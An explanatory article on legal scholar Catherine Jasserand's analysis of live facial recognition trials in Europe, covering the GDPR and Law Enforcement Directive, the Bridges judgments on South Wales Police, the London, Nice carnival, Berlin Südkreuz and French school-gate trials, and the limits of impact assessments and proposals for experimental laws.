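# Catherine Jasserand on Facial Recognition Trials in Public Spaces and EU Law

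## Jasserand's question and the law that applies to a trial

Live facial recognition compares the faces of people passing a camera, with little or no delay, against a stored set of faces called a watchlist. Police forces and other public authorities in Europe have tested it on the public, often with little public debate. In a 2023 handbook chapter, the legal scholar Catherine Jasserand asked whether European data protection law has adequate rules for such trials.

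Jasserand qualified as a lawyer in France and New York and completed a doctoral thesis on police reuse of biometric data at the University of Groningen in 2019. According to IViR's *C.A. Jasserand*, a profile by the Amsterdam institute where she is a fellow, she later returned to Groningen as an assistant professor and now works as an independent researcher. Before returning, she worked on DATAFACE, an EU-funded project at KU Leuven in Belgium on facial recognition in public spaces and the rights to privacy and data protection. The project ran from September 2020 to August 2023 and was prompted by British police experiments in 2018, according to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition use in public spaces under the microscope in EAB event*. Her chapter from the project, *Experiments with facial recognition technologies in public spaces* (Jasserand, 2023), drew on trials in France and the United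 Kingdom, looked for gaps in the existing frameworks, and proposed three tools for an experimental approach. The first, a data protection impact assessment (DPIA), is a written assessment of the risks to people's rights, which an authority must make before high-risk processing of personal data begins. The second, experimental legislation, permits something for a limited time and scope so that lawmakers can evaluate it before they make a permanent rule. The third is a regulatory sandbox, in which an authority supervises the development and testing of a new system for a limited time. The project's final report, CORDIS's *Close Up*, on the European Commission's research database, presents the work on regulating experiments as filling a gap in the research.

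### What the camera does to a passer-by

Jasserand (2025) describes the steps of facial recognition in the lecture slides *The EU regulation on the use of biometrics in law enforcement*. A camera captures images. Software finds the faces in each frame, improves the image quality and extracts the features that distinguish one face from another. It converts those features into a template, a mathematical representation of the face, and compares the template with stored ones.

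According to *Guidelines 05/2022 on the use of facial recognition technology* (2022), the software estimates the probability that two templates come from the same person, and treats them as a match if the estimate exceeds a threshold. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, issued this version of the guidelines as a consultation draft and finalised them in 2023. The system's user or developer sets the threshold. Raising it reduces false alerts but lets more wanted people go undetected. In a police deployment, a match triggers an alert, and an officer decides whether to stop the person.

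Lawyers and engineers distinguish two uses of facial recognition. Verification is a one-to-one comparison, as when a passport gate checks that the traveller is the person in the passport. Identification is a one-to-many comparison, in which the system searches a database for anyone who resembles the face in front of the camera. Identification does not require a name. In her chapter on necessity in *Next Democratic Frontiers for Facial Recognition Technology (FRT)* (Menéndez González and Mobilio, eds., 2025), Jasserand defines it as finding out whether the person is known in any of the databases searched. The EDPB also counts it as identification when a system follows an unnamed man through a crowd by his face.

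Live facial recognition is a form of identification, so the system has to process everyone who passes the camera. It can rule a person out only after making a template of their face and comparing it with the watchlist. Suppose 10,000 people walk past a camera in a day, and five of them are among the 500 faces on the watchlist. If the software captures each person once, it makes 10,000 templates and five million comparisons, and 9,995 of the templates belong to people who are not on the watchlist. For this reason, Jasserand considers mass surveillance inevitable in real-time use, as Biometric Update reported from a workshop on the project.

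The EDPB considers the processing of biometric data a serious interference with fundamental rights in itself, whatever the outcome of the comparison. The board says this is true even if the system deletes the template of an unmatched face immediately. EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, welcomed that statement. Deletion still matters later in the legal analysis, because it affects how serious the interference is and therefore whether the state can justify it.

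### Two laws for one camera

EU law attaches its strictest data protection rules to "biometric data", a term whose definition Jasserand's slides break into four elements. The data must be personal data; result from specific technical processing; relate to a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics; and allow or confirm that person's unique identification. The definition covers templates and facial images that software has transformed for recognition, but not ordinary photographs or CCTV footage that no one has processed for recognition. Jasserand notes that the meaning and scope of the fourth element remain uncertain, which matters for passers-by whose templates the system makes only to rule them out. Menéndez González and Mobilio point out that some recent systems do not use templates, which might change the legal analysis.

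The rules that apply depend on who processes the data and why. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers most processing of personal data and applies directly in every member state. The Law Enforcement Directive (LED), in full the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2016/680 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), applies instead when two conditions are met. First, the body in charge must be a "competent authority", meaning a public authority with powers over crime or public security, or another body to which national law has given such powers. Second, it must process the data to prevent, investigate, detect or prosecute crime, to execute criminal penalties, or to guard against threats to public security. A police force is a competent authority, but it doesn't keep its staff's holiday records for any of these purposes, so the GDPR governs those records. Because the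 LED is a directive, police follow the national laws that implement it, and these can set a higher standard of protection. Neither the GDPR nor the LED covers activities outside the scope of EU law.

According to Lawne's *Biometrics in the EU*, Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits processing biometric data to uniquely identify a person unless that person explicitly consents or another condition in Article 9(2) applies. For a public authority, the most relevant other conditions are substantial public interest and scientific research, both of which need a basis in EU or national law.

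Under Article 10 of the LED, police may process biometric data for unique identification only where this is strictly necessary, subject to appropriate safeguards, and on one of three grounds: a law authorises it, it protects someone's vital interests, or the person has manifestly made the data public. Strict necessity means that no less intrusive measure would achieve the aim equally well. The EDPB reads the phrase more strictly, to mean "indispensable" and to exclude any general or systematic processing. Its guidelines do not bind courts, but if courts adopted that reading, a camera that creates biometric templates of everyone on a street would probably fail the test.

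Consent is not one of the three grounds in Article 10, so a police force acting under the LED cannot rely on volunteers' agreement, as a city can under the GDPR. The police need a law, which may add the volunteers' agreement as a safeguard. The third ground offers little help either. The EDPB does not accept that people who publish a photograph have made public the biometric data that software can extract from it, and someone walking down a street has not even published a photograph.

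Both instruments require a DPIA where processing is likely to create a high risk to people's rights, and Jasserand's slides give facial recognition in public spaces as an example. Under Article 27 of the LED, the body that wants to run the system writes the assessment, which must describe the planned processing, assess the risks, and set out the measures and safeguards against them. Under Article 28, the police must consult the data protection authority before starting a new filing system that would involve high risk. If the authority thinks the plan is unlawful, it has up to six weeks to give written advice, plus a further month for complex cases, and it can also use its enforcement powers. The EDPB recommends that police publish the DPIA or at least its main findings, but the LED does not require this.

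### The rights behind the data protection rules

Fundamental rights rank above these two instruments. Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects private life. The convention binds both the United Kingdom and France, and the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg makes the final rulings on it. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects private life in Article 7 and personal data separately in Article 8. People keep some of this protection in the street. In her 2025 chapter, Jasserand cites Strasbourg judgments on the expectation of privacy in public places and on control over one's own image. She adds that people who know a camera might identify them may avoid demonstrations or keep quiet at them.

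None of these rights is absolute. Article 52(1) of the Charter permits a restriction if it meets five conditions, which Jasserand's chapter sets out:

- The restriction has a basis in law.
- It respects the essence of the right.
- It pursues an objective of general interest.
- It is necessary to achieve that objective.
- It is proportionate in the narrow sense, so that the gain outweighs the harm to the right.

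Under the convention's similar test, an interference must be in accordance with the law and "necessary in a democratic society" for an aim such as public safety or the prevention of crime. Jasserand's later work focuses on necessity, the condition she thinks courts and legislators most often skip or merge into proportionality.

The Strasbourg court first ruled on police facial recognition in public spaces in July 2023, in *Glukhin v Russia*. It found against Russia, whose police had used the technology to identify, locate and arrest a peaceful demonstrator in the Moscow underground. Jasserand observes that the court kept to the circumstances of the case and left open which police uses might be legitimate. The judgment is therefore of limited help to someone planning a trial, beyond the warning against using intrusive technology for a minor offence.

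### One test, three organisers

Suppose a camera runs the same software at the entrance to a pedestrian street for two weeks, and only the trial's organiser and purpose change.

In the first version, a city government runs the test with 50 residents who have agreed to let the system search for them, and a match has no police consequence. The GDPR governs this volunteer trial. The volunteers' explicit consent does not cover the shoppers who walk through the same frame. *Take-Aways (AI)*, from the Swiss data law site datenrecht.ch, explains the EDPB's strict position on this point with the board's own example. A hotel stores the faces of its VIP guests, with their consent, so that the system can recognise them on arrival. According to the board, the hotel also needs the consent of every other guest whose face it scans, although it holds no template with which to identify them. By the same reasoning,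 the city needs either a separate lane that only consenting people enter or a law that authorises it to scan the rest. Some cities, however, have public security powers of their own. If such a city runs the test to protect a crowd, it may count as a competent authority, and the LED would apply instead of the GDPR.

In the second version, the police load the system with a watchlist of people they are actually seeking, and officers stop anyone it matches. There is little doubt that the LED governs this operational trial, because a competent authority is processing data to detect crime and find suspects. The police need a law that authorises the processing, and they must show that it is strictly necessary. Putting up a notice that announces a "trial" changes neither requirement. The EDPB also considers an interference with people's rights most likely unjustified when no evidence links them,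 even remotely, to crime, which is the case for almost everyone on the street.

In the third version, the police run the camera only to measure how often it errs. They put 50 of their own staff on the watchlist, nobody acts on an alert, and at the end they delete everything except the error rates. This is the difficult version because it is unclear whether the processing is "for the purposes of" preventing or detecting crime.

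One can argue that a trial serves law enforcement purposes, because the police may want to use the tool to catch offenders, and Article 4(3) of the LED expressly allows scientific and statistical use for those purposes. But one can also argue that measuring software is research, since it doesn't prevent or detect any crime. Article 9(2) supports the research reading. Where national law gives the police tasks other than law enforcement, the GDPR applies to the processing for those tasks, including scientific research and statistics. If the police fill the watchlist with custody photographs, which they collected for law enforcement, and the test counts as a different purpose, Article 9(1) requires a law that authorises the new use, and the GDPR then governs it.

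The directive's wording does not settle which law applies to a trial. A workable test is whether an officer may act on an alert. If a match can lead to a stop, the police are pursuing a law enforcement purpose, whatever else they hope to learn. If no match can lead to a stop, applying the GDPR seems more natural, though a court could disagree.

The choice between the GDPR and the LED affects whether the police can rely on the explicit consent of the 50 members of staff. Such consent is a possible ground under the GDPR, though an employee's consent to an employer's request is open to doubt, but it is not a ground under Article 10 of the LED. The choice also affects what people learn about the test, since Article 13 of the LED lets member states delay or withhold some information to protect investigations. It makes less difference to the passers-by. They have not consented, so under either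 instrument the police need a law that permits them to scan the street. If the LED applies, the police must also explain why a closed site with volunteers, or existing footage, would not have measured the errors equally well.

### No separate rules for a police trial

Neither the GDPR nor the LED has a separate regime for police trials in public. The LED mentions new technologies in its articles on DPIAs and prior consultation, and it mentions scientific and statistical use, but it has no category for a temporary test on the public. A police force that tries out live facial recognition for two weeks must therefore meet the same conditions as one that installs it permanently. This protects the public in one respect, because the police cannot lower the standard by calling a deployment an experiment. But neither instrument requires them to run a trial as an experiment by stating beforehand what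 they want to find out, setting an end date, having outsiders evaluate the results, or stopping if the results are poor. A study led by the University of Birmingham and Guanghua Law School concluded that real-world trials by British and European police lack rigorous oversight, according to the university's *Police facial recognition trials resemble a ‘Wild West’*.

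## The London and South Wales police trials

British police tested live facial recognition under their general powers because no law specifically covered it. Between 2016 and 2019, London's Metropolitan Police ran ten operational trials, using watchlists of people it was actually seeking. It tested the cameras at the Notting Hill Carnival and the Remembrance Sunday parade, in Soho and the town centres of Stratford and Romford, and at the port of Hull, on arriving and departing ferry passengers. The watchlists included people wanted on arrest warrants, people barred from the carnival, missing people, and people officers considered vulnerable.

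The London cameras scanned about 18,260 faces. Officers stopped someone after an alert on 27 occasions, confirmed ten of the matches and made nine arrests. Most arrests came in the last few trials, after the force enlarged the watchlist from about 250 people to more than 2,000.

South Wales Police led the testing nationally with Home Office funding and ran its trials on a larger scale. According to the Court of Appeal's judgment in *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020), the force used live facial recognition at about 50 public events between May 2017 and April 2019, and may have scanned 500,000 faces in 2017 and 2018. Gikay (2023), in *Regulating Use by Law Enforcement Authorities of Live Facial Recognition Technology*, counts 15 arrests from 13 deployments in 2017.

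One of these took place on 21 December 2017 in Queen Street, a shopping street in Cardiff. A marked van scanned passers-by from 8 a.m. to 4 p.m. Its three watchlists held 919 people: one suspect in a serious crime, 382 people wanted on warrants, and 536 who were, in effect, all the suspects in the force's area. When the software found a possible match, a police officer compared the two images and dismissed the alert or passed it to colleagues nearby. The software produced ten alerts that day. Eight were correct, and two led to arrests. The system deleted unmatched faces at once, though the force kept the ordinary video for 31 days.

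Neither force asked passers-by for consent. Both relied on the common law, which is law developed through judges' decisions. It lets the police take steps to prevent crime and collect information for that purpose.

### Why "trial" is a disputed word

Neither force had committed to using facial recognition permanently when it began its trials, and the Metropolitan Police set technical objectives for each trial, such as finding out how watchlist size affected results. A test with volunteers can measure how well software matches faces, but only a trial in real conditions can show whether officers can find the right person in a crowd and stop them lawfully.

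For the person stopped, a trial is an ordinary police operation, and an arrest has the same consequences as any other. During the first London trials, passers-by could not avoid the cameras until the Information Commissioner, who heads the UK's data protection authority, and civil society groups insisted on a way round them. Some officers then treated avoiding the cameras as suspicious, although they had been told at the Stratford briefing that avoidance alone was not.

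The forces also neglected some of what makes a trial useful. South Wales Police stated little purpose beyond testing the technology's "overall utility". The Metropolitan Police put information about its trials on its website only in July 2018, after five had taken place. If an officer's power to act on an alert distinguishes law enforcement from research, as the previous section suggested, all of these deployments were law enforcement.

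### Three evaluations and one set of figures

The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, evaluated the London trials for the police and reported in 2020 that live facial recognition was a valuable tool that improved arrest rates. Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray of the University of Essex had published a far more critical independent evaluation in 2019. They objected that the police were secretive about the trials, failed to consult local communities and used overly broad watchlists, which could include people wanted on weak intelligence as well as those wanted on a warrant.

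Both findings can be true, because a camera can help the police make arrests even if they use it unlawfully. But nine arrests are weak evidence for the laboratory's conclusion, especially since we don't know how many of the nine people officers would have found by ordinary means.

Davies, Innes and Dawson of Cardiff University evaluated the South Wales deployments in 2018. They found that poor watchlist images, some taken from social media, made the system perform worse. They also ran a separate controlled test of image quality. They could not say what effect, if any, the technology had on crime prevention. They recommended that the police open their decisions about the size and make-up of watchlists to public scrutiny.

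Much of the argument about accuracy comes from dividing the same errors by different totals. In London, officers confirmed ten of the 27 matches that led to a stop, which leaves 17 that they did not confirm. Counting those 17 as mistakes, the results look like this:

- **Faces scanned:** 17 mistakes among 18,260 faces is an error rate of about 0.09%, so the system appears to be 99.9% accurate.
- **People stopped:** 17 mistakes in 27 stops is an error rate of 63%.
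- **Alerts:** Some alerts never lead to a stop, because the operator rejects them or officers lose the person in the crowd. Suppose there were 13 of these, making 40 alerts in total. Only ten of the 40 would be confirmed matches, or 25%.

The first figure measures how likely passers-by are to be stopped by mistake. The second measures how well officers and software perform together, and the third shows how far an officer can trust an alert. The third also depends on how many wanted people walk past. If fewer do, a larger share of the alerts will be false, even though the software has not changed.

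The Court of Appeal recorded that a police witness reviewed 290 South Wales Police alerts from June 2017 to June 2018 and found that 82 of them, or 28%, were correct. The share that was correct was 34% for alerts about men and 18% for alerts about women. Many of the false alerts about women involved two people on the watchlist whose features were so generic that they matched many faces.

These figures exclude wanted people who walked past without triggering an alert. Fussey and Murray pointed out that in an operational trial nobody knows these people were there. Counting such misses requires volunteers whose movements the organisers already know.

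### Bridges loses in 2019

Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner from Cardiff, believed that the South Wales cameras had scanned him twice, once in Queen Street and once at a protest outside a defence exhibition in March 2018. The system would have deleted his data, so the police could not check and accepted his account. Supported by the campaign group Liberty, Bridges challenged both deployments and the continuing use of the system.

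Two High Court judges, sitting as the Divisional Court, ruled for the police in September 2019 but accepted much of what Bridges said about the technology. They held that scanning a face interferes with private life even if the system deletes the data moments later. They also held that the police process the personal data of people they can't name, because the system distinguishes each person from everyone else. The judges classed this as the sensitive processing of biometric data. For UK law at least, that resolves the doubt about whether the stricter protection covers passers-by who are scanned only to be ruled out.

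But the judges found the interference lawful, strictly necessary and proportionate. They thought the Data Protection Act 2018, a government code of practice on surveillance cameras and the force's own policies together placed sufficient limits on the police. They made some allowance for the trial because the force might improve its policies during it, and they did not consider the existing policies deficient just because they could be improved.

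The case matters outside Britain because Part 3 of the 2018 Act implemented the LED in UK law at the time. The two deployments took place before the Act came into force, but all the parties asked the judges to treat them as if the Act had applied.

### Three grounds succeed on appeal

In August 2020 the Court of Appeal reversed the decision on three of five grounds. The judges did not accept that a weaker legal basis was enough for a trial. They said that testing a new technology doesn't change whether an interference has a sufficient legal basis.

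The first successful ground was that the police had too much discretion over whom they could look for and where. One force document allowed the watchlist to include "other persons where intelligence is required", which could mean anyone of interest to the police. The force had also written that it used the system at all types of event, from music and sport to indoor arenas, but this described past use without limiting where the police could use it next. They did not need reasonable grounds to think that someone on the watchlist would be at a chosen location.

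The court accepted that a force's published policies can supply the necessary law without an Act of Parliament, if they limit officers' choices clearly enough. It also wanted the rules to require automatic deletion of unmatched faces, rather than merely describe it.

The second successful ground, that the force's DPIA was deficient, followed from the first. The force had written the DPIA on the assumption that its use of the system complied with the right to private life. Because that assumption was wrong, the force had not properly assessed the risks to people's rights or the measures needed to deal with them.

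The equality duty requires British public bodies to have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination. South Wales Police had never checked whether its software made more mistakes with women or with people from ethnic minorities. The manufacturer refused to release details of the faces it had used to train the software, citing commercial confidentiality.

The police witness had found no sign of bias, since people he classed as "white north European" accounted for 98% of the correct alerts and 98.5% of the false ones. The court held that this was not enough, because nobody knew the ethnic make-up of the crowd that the cameras had scanned. It also held that the force could not rely on an officer's check of each alert, since people also misidentify faces. Although the judges did not find that the software was biased, they held that the force should have tried to find out, especially before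 or during a trial.

### The failed proportionality argument

Bridges also argued that the 2019 judges should have weighed the effect on everyone the cameras scanned, and not only on him. The Court of Appeal disagreed. Each passer-by had suffered a negligible intrusion, and in its view a negligible intrusion does not become weightier because it happens to many people. (It also rejected a fifth ground, about whether a policy document was detailed enough.)

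This is the least convincing part of the judgment. The main objection to live facial recognition is that it scans a whole crowd to find a few people, and a test applied to one passer-by at a time cannot take that into account. The judges did say that it might be right to count everyone affected when someone challenges a general policy instead of two particular deployments. Their view was also unnecessary to the result, because they had already found the deployments unlawful.

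The appeal did not test the 2019 finding of strict necessity either. Bridges's lawyers did not argue that a less intrusive measure would have worked. The Information Commissioner argued that the scanning was not strictly necessary, but the court held that the point was outside the scope of the appeal.

### What the judgment permits

The court declared the deployments unlawful but did not order the police to stop using the technology, so both sides could claim support from the ruling. Matthew Ryder, a lawyer who led an independent review of the law on biometric data in 2022, found that people interpreted it in sharply different ways. Some thought the court had accepted live facial recognition in principle and asked only for better paperwork, while others thought it had found the legal framework inadequate.

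In a 2020 statement, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) called the judgment a useful step towards a clear legal framework. Gikay argues for building on it gradually, with national rules on watchlists and limits on the time, place and context of deployments, which ministers or police forces could adopt without a new Act. The final report of Jasserand's DATAFACE project, published on CORDIS, is more critical and states that British police have resumed using the technology without any clear legal framework.

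The judgment supports a fairly narrow reading, under which a police force can try facial recognition again if it publishes clear limits on whom it seeks and where, but must still show that each deployment is necessary and proportionate. Jasserand's criticism still has merit, because this approach lets the police write many of the rules that are supposed to restrain them.

### What a DPIA can and cannot do

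*Bridges* is a useful test of the first of Jasserand's three tools, the DPIA. Under section 64 of the 2018 Act, as under the LED, the police write the DPIA themselves. The data protection authority can object, but the police do not need its approval to begin. A court reviews the document only if someone sues. Bridges brought his claim in October 2018 and won in August 2020, long after the force had completed the deployments he complained about.

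Even the courts disagreed about what a DPIA has to achieve. The Divisional Court held that a conscientious assessment was enough, and that the force had made one. The Court of Appeal held that the DPIA failed because the rules on watchlists and locations were too vague, a problem the force could not have fixed by redrafting the DPIA alone. The court did not find the DPIA careless, since the force had recognised in it that the right to private life was relevant and had said openly that it meant to process as many people as possible.

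A DPIA can still expose such a problem early. In its DPIA, the force listed suspects, people who posed a risk and vulnerable people as those it might seek, but left out the "intelligence" category that appeared in its earlier privacy assessment. An outside reviewer comparing the two documents would have had reason to ask which one officers were following. For London, a reviewer could have asked how serious an offence had to be before a suspect went on the watchlist, since the police did not specify this in their assessments.

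Deciding how serious the offence must be, however, means deciding how much intrusion the public should accept, and a risk assessment gives the police no authority to do that. A DPIA also does not require them to say what a trial is meant to find out or what result would count as failure. The equality duty did more here because it obliged the force to look for information it did not have. CORDIS reports that DATAFACE based its policy options for experiments on risk assessment. *Bridges* suggests that such an assessment works only if a law has already set the limits and someone outside the police checks the assessment before the cameras go up.

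### From Croydon to Oxford Street

The Metropolitan Police adopted live facial recognition for regular use in January 2020, and its use across Britain has since grown far beyond the scale of the trials. Police scanned nearly five million faces in 2024 and made over 600 arrests, according to an investigation reported in City AM's *AI watchdog slams government over facial recognition rollout*. The article also quotes the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI and data, as saying that this expansion was happening in a "legislative void".

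In 2025 the force announced fixed cameras for Croydon, in south London. According to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026), more than 470,000 people passed them during a six-month pilot, which led to 173 arrests. That is about one arrest for every 2,700 people, compared with one for every 2,000 faces in the early London trials. The number of arrests does not show how often the system was wrong. News reports often call the cameras permanent, but SC Media describes them as temporarily mounted on lampposts and similar structures, with officers monitoring them remotely.

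The force then decided to extend the scheme to the West End and Soho by the end of 2026. Cameras were due on Oxford Street in December, according to Crow's Nest's *Met Police deploys live facial recognition* (2026).

The High Court recently upheld the Metropolitan Police's live facial recognition policy, adopted in September 2024. Shaun Thompson, a community worker, and Silkie Carlo, the director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, had challenged the policy. Thompson was stopped in central London after the software mistook him for his brother, who was on a watchlist. Officers threatened to arrest him when he refused to give his fingerprints, according to CMS's *High Court upholds Metropolitan Police's live facial recognition policy*.

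In April 2026 the High Court dismissed their claim. It rejected the argument that the policy gave officers too much discretion over when, where and against whom they used the cameras, Local Government Lawyer reports. The judges thought people could foresee the consequences of entering an area with cameras "to a degree that is reasonable in the circumstances", as quoted by LBC.

The ruling suggests that a force can meet the main objection in *Bridges* by rewriting its own policy. But Page (2026), in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*, points out that the claimants framed their challenge narrowly and that significant questions remain unanswered. For example, a policy that clearly tells people the police will scan them may not show that the scanning is strictly necessary.

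Parliament may yet legislate on police use of facial recognition. Privacy International's *Toward Regulation* reports that in July 2025 the Home Secretary, Yvette Cooper, promised "a proper, clear governance framework", though it was unclear whether this would be a law. Liberty's director told Foot (2026), in *Liberty slams Met on facial recognition*, that by June 2026 the government had committed to a dedicated legal framework. No law was in place, and she asked the police to pause until there was one. Legislation was still pending in September, when IBTimes UK's *Met Police Pushes Ahead With Facial Recognition Rollout Despite Calls for Regulation* (2026) reported that the West End plan would go ahead.

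Police have continued to announce trials. *'Orwellian mass surveillance'* (Jaffer, 2026) describes trials by the Metropolitan Police and the British Transport Police at stations and shopping centres. According to Big Brother Watch (2026), 100 Metropolitan Police officers were testing handheld devices in November 2026 that let them scan a person's face on the street.

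## The Nice carnival trial and France's attempts at an experimental law

In February 2019, the city of Nice held France's best-known trial of live facial recognition at its carnival. The watchlist consisted of city employees who played runaways, missing people and terrorism suspects. Unlike the British trials, this one used volunteers, and a match did not lead to police action.

The idea came from Confidentia, a supplier in Monaco, which offered the city AnyVision, Israeli-made software that could run on the city's existing CCTV cameras. The city's own report, *Expérimentation reconnaissance faciale* (Ville de Nice, 2019), lists two uses to test. One was access control, in which the system checked people one at a time against a list of authorised staff. The other was finding a "person of interest" in a moving crowd.

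The test area covered about a third of the security gates at one carnival entrance. The city also used a staff entrance that few people used. Visitors who chose the test gates received a notice about the trial and a wristband as a sign of consent. Anyone else could use the other gates, and minors could not take part.

City police then acted out a series of searches, testing the software by day and by night, and on volunteers in caps and sunglasses. One volunteer supplied a 40-year-old photograph. In another test, the city put one of two identical twins on the watchlist and sent both in together, and the software flagged only the twin on the list. When an alert sounded in the control room, operators radioed officers on the ground, who approached the volunteer or staged an arrest.

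### Three days, 50 volunteers and 5,000 visitors

Accounts of the trial differ on its length. Ville de Nice's *Mentions d'information* (2019), the city's notice to volunteers, gives the dates as 16, 19 and 20 February. The city's later report gives the same dates and records four parades over the three days. Biometric Update's *Facial recognition software tested during Carnival in Nice* mentions only the last two days. *Safe City Project in Nice*, a commentary from the AI-Regulation Chair in Grenoble, gives 16 February to 2 March, which are probably the dates of the carnival itself.

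Reported numbers of participants range from five to more than 5,000 because the sources counted different groups. About 50 city employees were on the watchlist, while more than 5,000 visitors agreed to walk past the cameras. Nice-Premium's *The city of Nice is experimenting with facial recognition* (2019) reports that the mayor, Christian Estrosi, spoke of 1,000 volunteers early in the trial. He probably meant the visitors up to then. The Connexion reported that the software identified eight volunteers, and *Nice*, a file on the trial by the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net, mentions five on the first day. These smaller numbers probably refer to particular tests. The file also cites a press report of six cameras, although the mayor had mentioned three in a letter before the trial.

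INA's *La reconnaissance faciale testée pour la première fois au carnaval de Nice* reports that the city put the volunteers' photographs into fictional databases of missing, wanted and banned people, contrary to some accounts, which suggest that the watchlist included real wanted people.

### What the CNIL had agreed to

On 18 February Estrosi announced on Twitter that the city had received authorisation for the trial three days earlier. The CNIL, the French data protection authority, corrected this the next day in nine tweets. It had stopped authorising biometric systems in advance when the GDPR took effect in 2018, so it had not authorised this one. Nice-Premium (2019) reported that the CNIL also regretted the urgency of the city's request. The city had written to it only on 1 February, and the two sides had met once.

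On 15 February, the city received a letter of advice from the CNIL, which La Quadrature du Net later obtained. The CNIL wrote that the law did not forbid the trial, that consent had to be explicit and free, and that the city had to update its DPIA. The trial began the next day. When La Quadrature du Net asked for the DPIA in March, after the trial had ended, the CNIL replied that it had not received an updated version. It had therefore not checked the final risk assessment.

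The CNIL also warned the city that it could not go beyond a test. If the city used the system for security, the LED would apply, and the city would need a law, or a decree reviewed by the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court.

### A perfect score from a small test

The city reported that it had met all its objectives, and officials said in August 2019 that the algorithm had recognised all 50 people. According to *Safe City Project in Nice*, which cites Le Monde, the CNIL replied that the city had not supplied figures on how well the system worked or on the effects of any bias linked to gender or skin colour.

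Even at face value, 50 out of 50 is weak evidence. If each volunteer walked past once, software that misses 6% of the people it should find would still find all 50 about one time in 20. With only eight volunteers, software that misses nearly a third of people would get a perfect score about as often. Fifty people are also too few to usefully compare error rates between groups, which was part of what the CNIL wanted to know.

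The city could have learned more from the 5,000 visitors. They were not on the watchlist, so any alert about them was a mistake, and there were enough of them to estimate a fairly reliable rate of false alerts, at least for a small watchlist.

Unlike the British police, the city could at least count the people the software missed. But the volunteers supplied a photograph and walked through the designated gate. Someone avoiding arrest would have used the other gates, which the city had to keep open so that consent was freely given. Relying on consent therefore prevented the city from testing a search for people who don't want to be found. One control room operator, who supported the technology, wrote in a report to the city that people wanted by the police might disguise themselves if they knew about it.

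The trial also could not show whether police would choose the right people for a watchlist or how they would treat a stranger after a false alert, because the people they stopped were colleagues playing a part.

The visitors' consent is also weak evidence of public support. An officer who handed out wristbands noticed that some people joined the test queue because it seemed to move faster, although they did not particularly favour facial recognition. Their consent may still be valid, since they could have queued elsewhere.

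The city also surveyed 821 carnival visitors a week later and reported that 96.5% wanted the technology authorised or strictly regulated. This figure combines two different answers, because someone who chose "strictly regulated" might accept very few uses. City staff asked the questions and filled in the forms, and more than half of the respondents were retired.

### Südkreuz station in Berlin

An earlier German trial was better designed to measure errors but handled consent less well. From August 2017 to July 2018, the federal police and the rail company Deutsche Bahn tested software from three manufacturers at Berlin's Südkreuz station. They recruited 312 volunteers for the first phase and 201 for the second, and gave each a €25 shopping voucher. The volunteers carried transmitters that showed when they passed a camera, so the organisers could count how often the software failed to recognise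 them over many months of ordinary station traffic.

But the volunteers mixed with ordinary passengers. Blue signs marked the area with facial recognition, and white signs marked the way around it. Germany's data protection commissioner had approved the trial on condition that participants gave informed consent. Critics argued that every passenger scanned was a participant, including people who had not noticed the signs. The organisers had not told even the volunteers that the transmitters also recorded speed and temperature.

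Nice asked visitors for consent before they entered the test area. In Berlin, passengers had to notice a sign and walk another way to avoid the test, which hardly counts as explicit consent. The German federal police saw potential in the technology, but in January 2020 the interior ministry decided not to install it immediately and to add ordinary cameras instead.

### Why pupils could not freely consent

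While Nice was preparing its carnival trial, the surrounding region, Provence-Alpes-Côte d'Azur, planned another. In December 2018 its council approved facial recognition gates at two secondary schools, Les Eucalyptus in Nice and Ampère in Marseille, using equipment from the American company Cisco. The gates would recognise pupils, and the system would also track visitors' movements. In *Caméras biométriques dans des lycées de la région PACA*, a question to the interior minister, Mélenchon put the number of volunteers at about 100 pupils.

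In October 2019 the CNIL objected that the gates were neither necessary nor proportionate for making entry quicker and safer, particularly as most of the pupils were minors. AFP's *La Cnil s'oppose à la reconnaissance faciale à l'entrée des lycées* (2019) quoted its statement.

La Quadrature du Net, a human rights group and a parents' federation had already gone to court. In February 2020 the Tribunal administratif de Marseille (2020) annulled the decision to launch the trial, for three reasons:

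- **Powers:** Supervising pupils is a matter for head teachers, and the region had no power to start such a trial.
- **Consent:** The region planned to have pupils, or the parents of minors, sign a form. But pupils are under the authority of the people who run their school, and the region had not planned enough safeguards to make their consent free and informed.
- **Need:** The region had not shown that faster and safer entry checks were a matter of public interest, or that badges, with CCTV if necessary, would not work well enough.

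The court held that a signature alone is not enough to show consent when the person signing is under the organiser's authority, but it did not hold that pupils can never consent. The same reasoning raises doubts about consent at the Nice carnival, where the people on the watchlist worked for the city that ran the trial. Nobody asked a court to decide whether they had consented freely.

*First Ever Decision of a French Court Applying GDPR to Facial Recognition*, another commentary from the AI-Regulation Chair, describes the gates as in place from February 2019. But the region told the court that it had been unable to carry out the trial because the CNIL had not authorised it. This explanation seems at odds with the CNIL's statement that it no longer authorises such systems, but in practice the CNIL's objection was enough to stop the project.

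### The CNIL's conditions for experiments

The CNIL published its general position on facial recognition in November 2019. According to its English summary, *Facial recognition* (2019), experiments must follow the same data protection rules as any other use. The government and parliament decide whether to allow experiments, while the CNIL advises on them and can investigate.

Inside Privacy's *French Supervisory Authority Publishes Guidance on Facial Recognition* explains that the organiser must show a need for highly reliable identity checks that no less intrusive method can meet. Some uses are therefore ruled out even as a test, and the CNIL gave school gates as an example. Organisers must also respect the people they scan, including by obtaining their consent and letting them withdraw it, as Vigo's *Reconnaissance faciale* (2019) notes. The trial must also be a genuine experiment, not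 a way to get people used to intrusive surveillance.

The CNIL cited the carnival as a legitimate use, describing it as a test on volunteers to filter access to the site. This description omits that the city was also rehearsing a search for suspects in a crowd, which it hoped to carry out for real.

### What an experimental law would add

Consent can provide a legal basis for a rehearsal of facial recognition but not for a police search, so a French authority would need a law to go beyond rehearsals. Supporters of the technology proposed an experimental law with a time limit, a list of permitted uses and a compulsory evaluation.

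In its 2019 report, Nice asked for an experimental law that would let it test new technologies in real conditions, with a committee to advise on whether each should become permanent. According to *French White Paper on Internal Security Makes Several Proposals*, the government's white paper proposed testing in stages. Authorities would begin with volunteers in a restricted area and move to real conditions only after checking that errors were limited and that staff could manage them.

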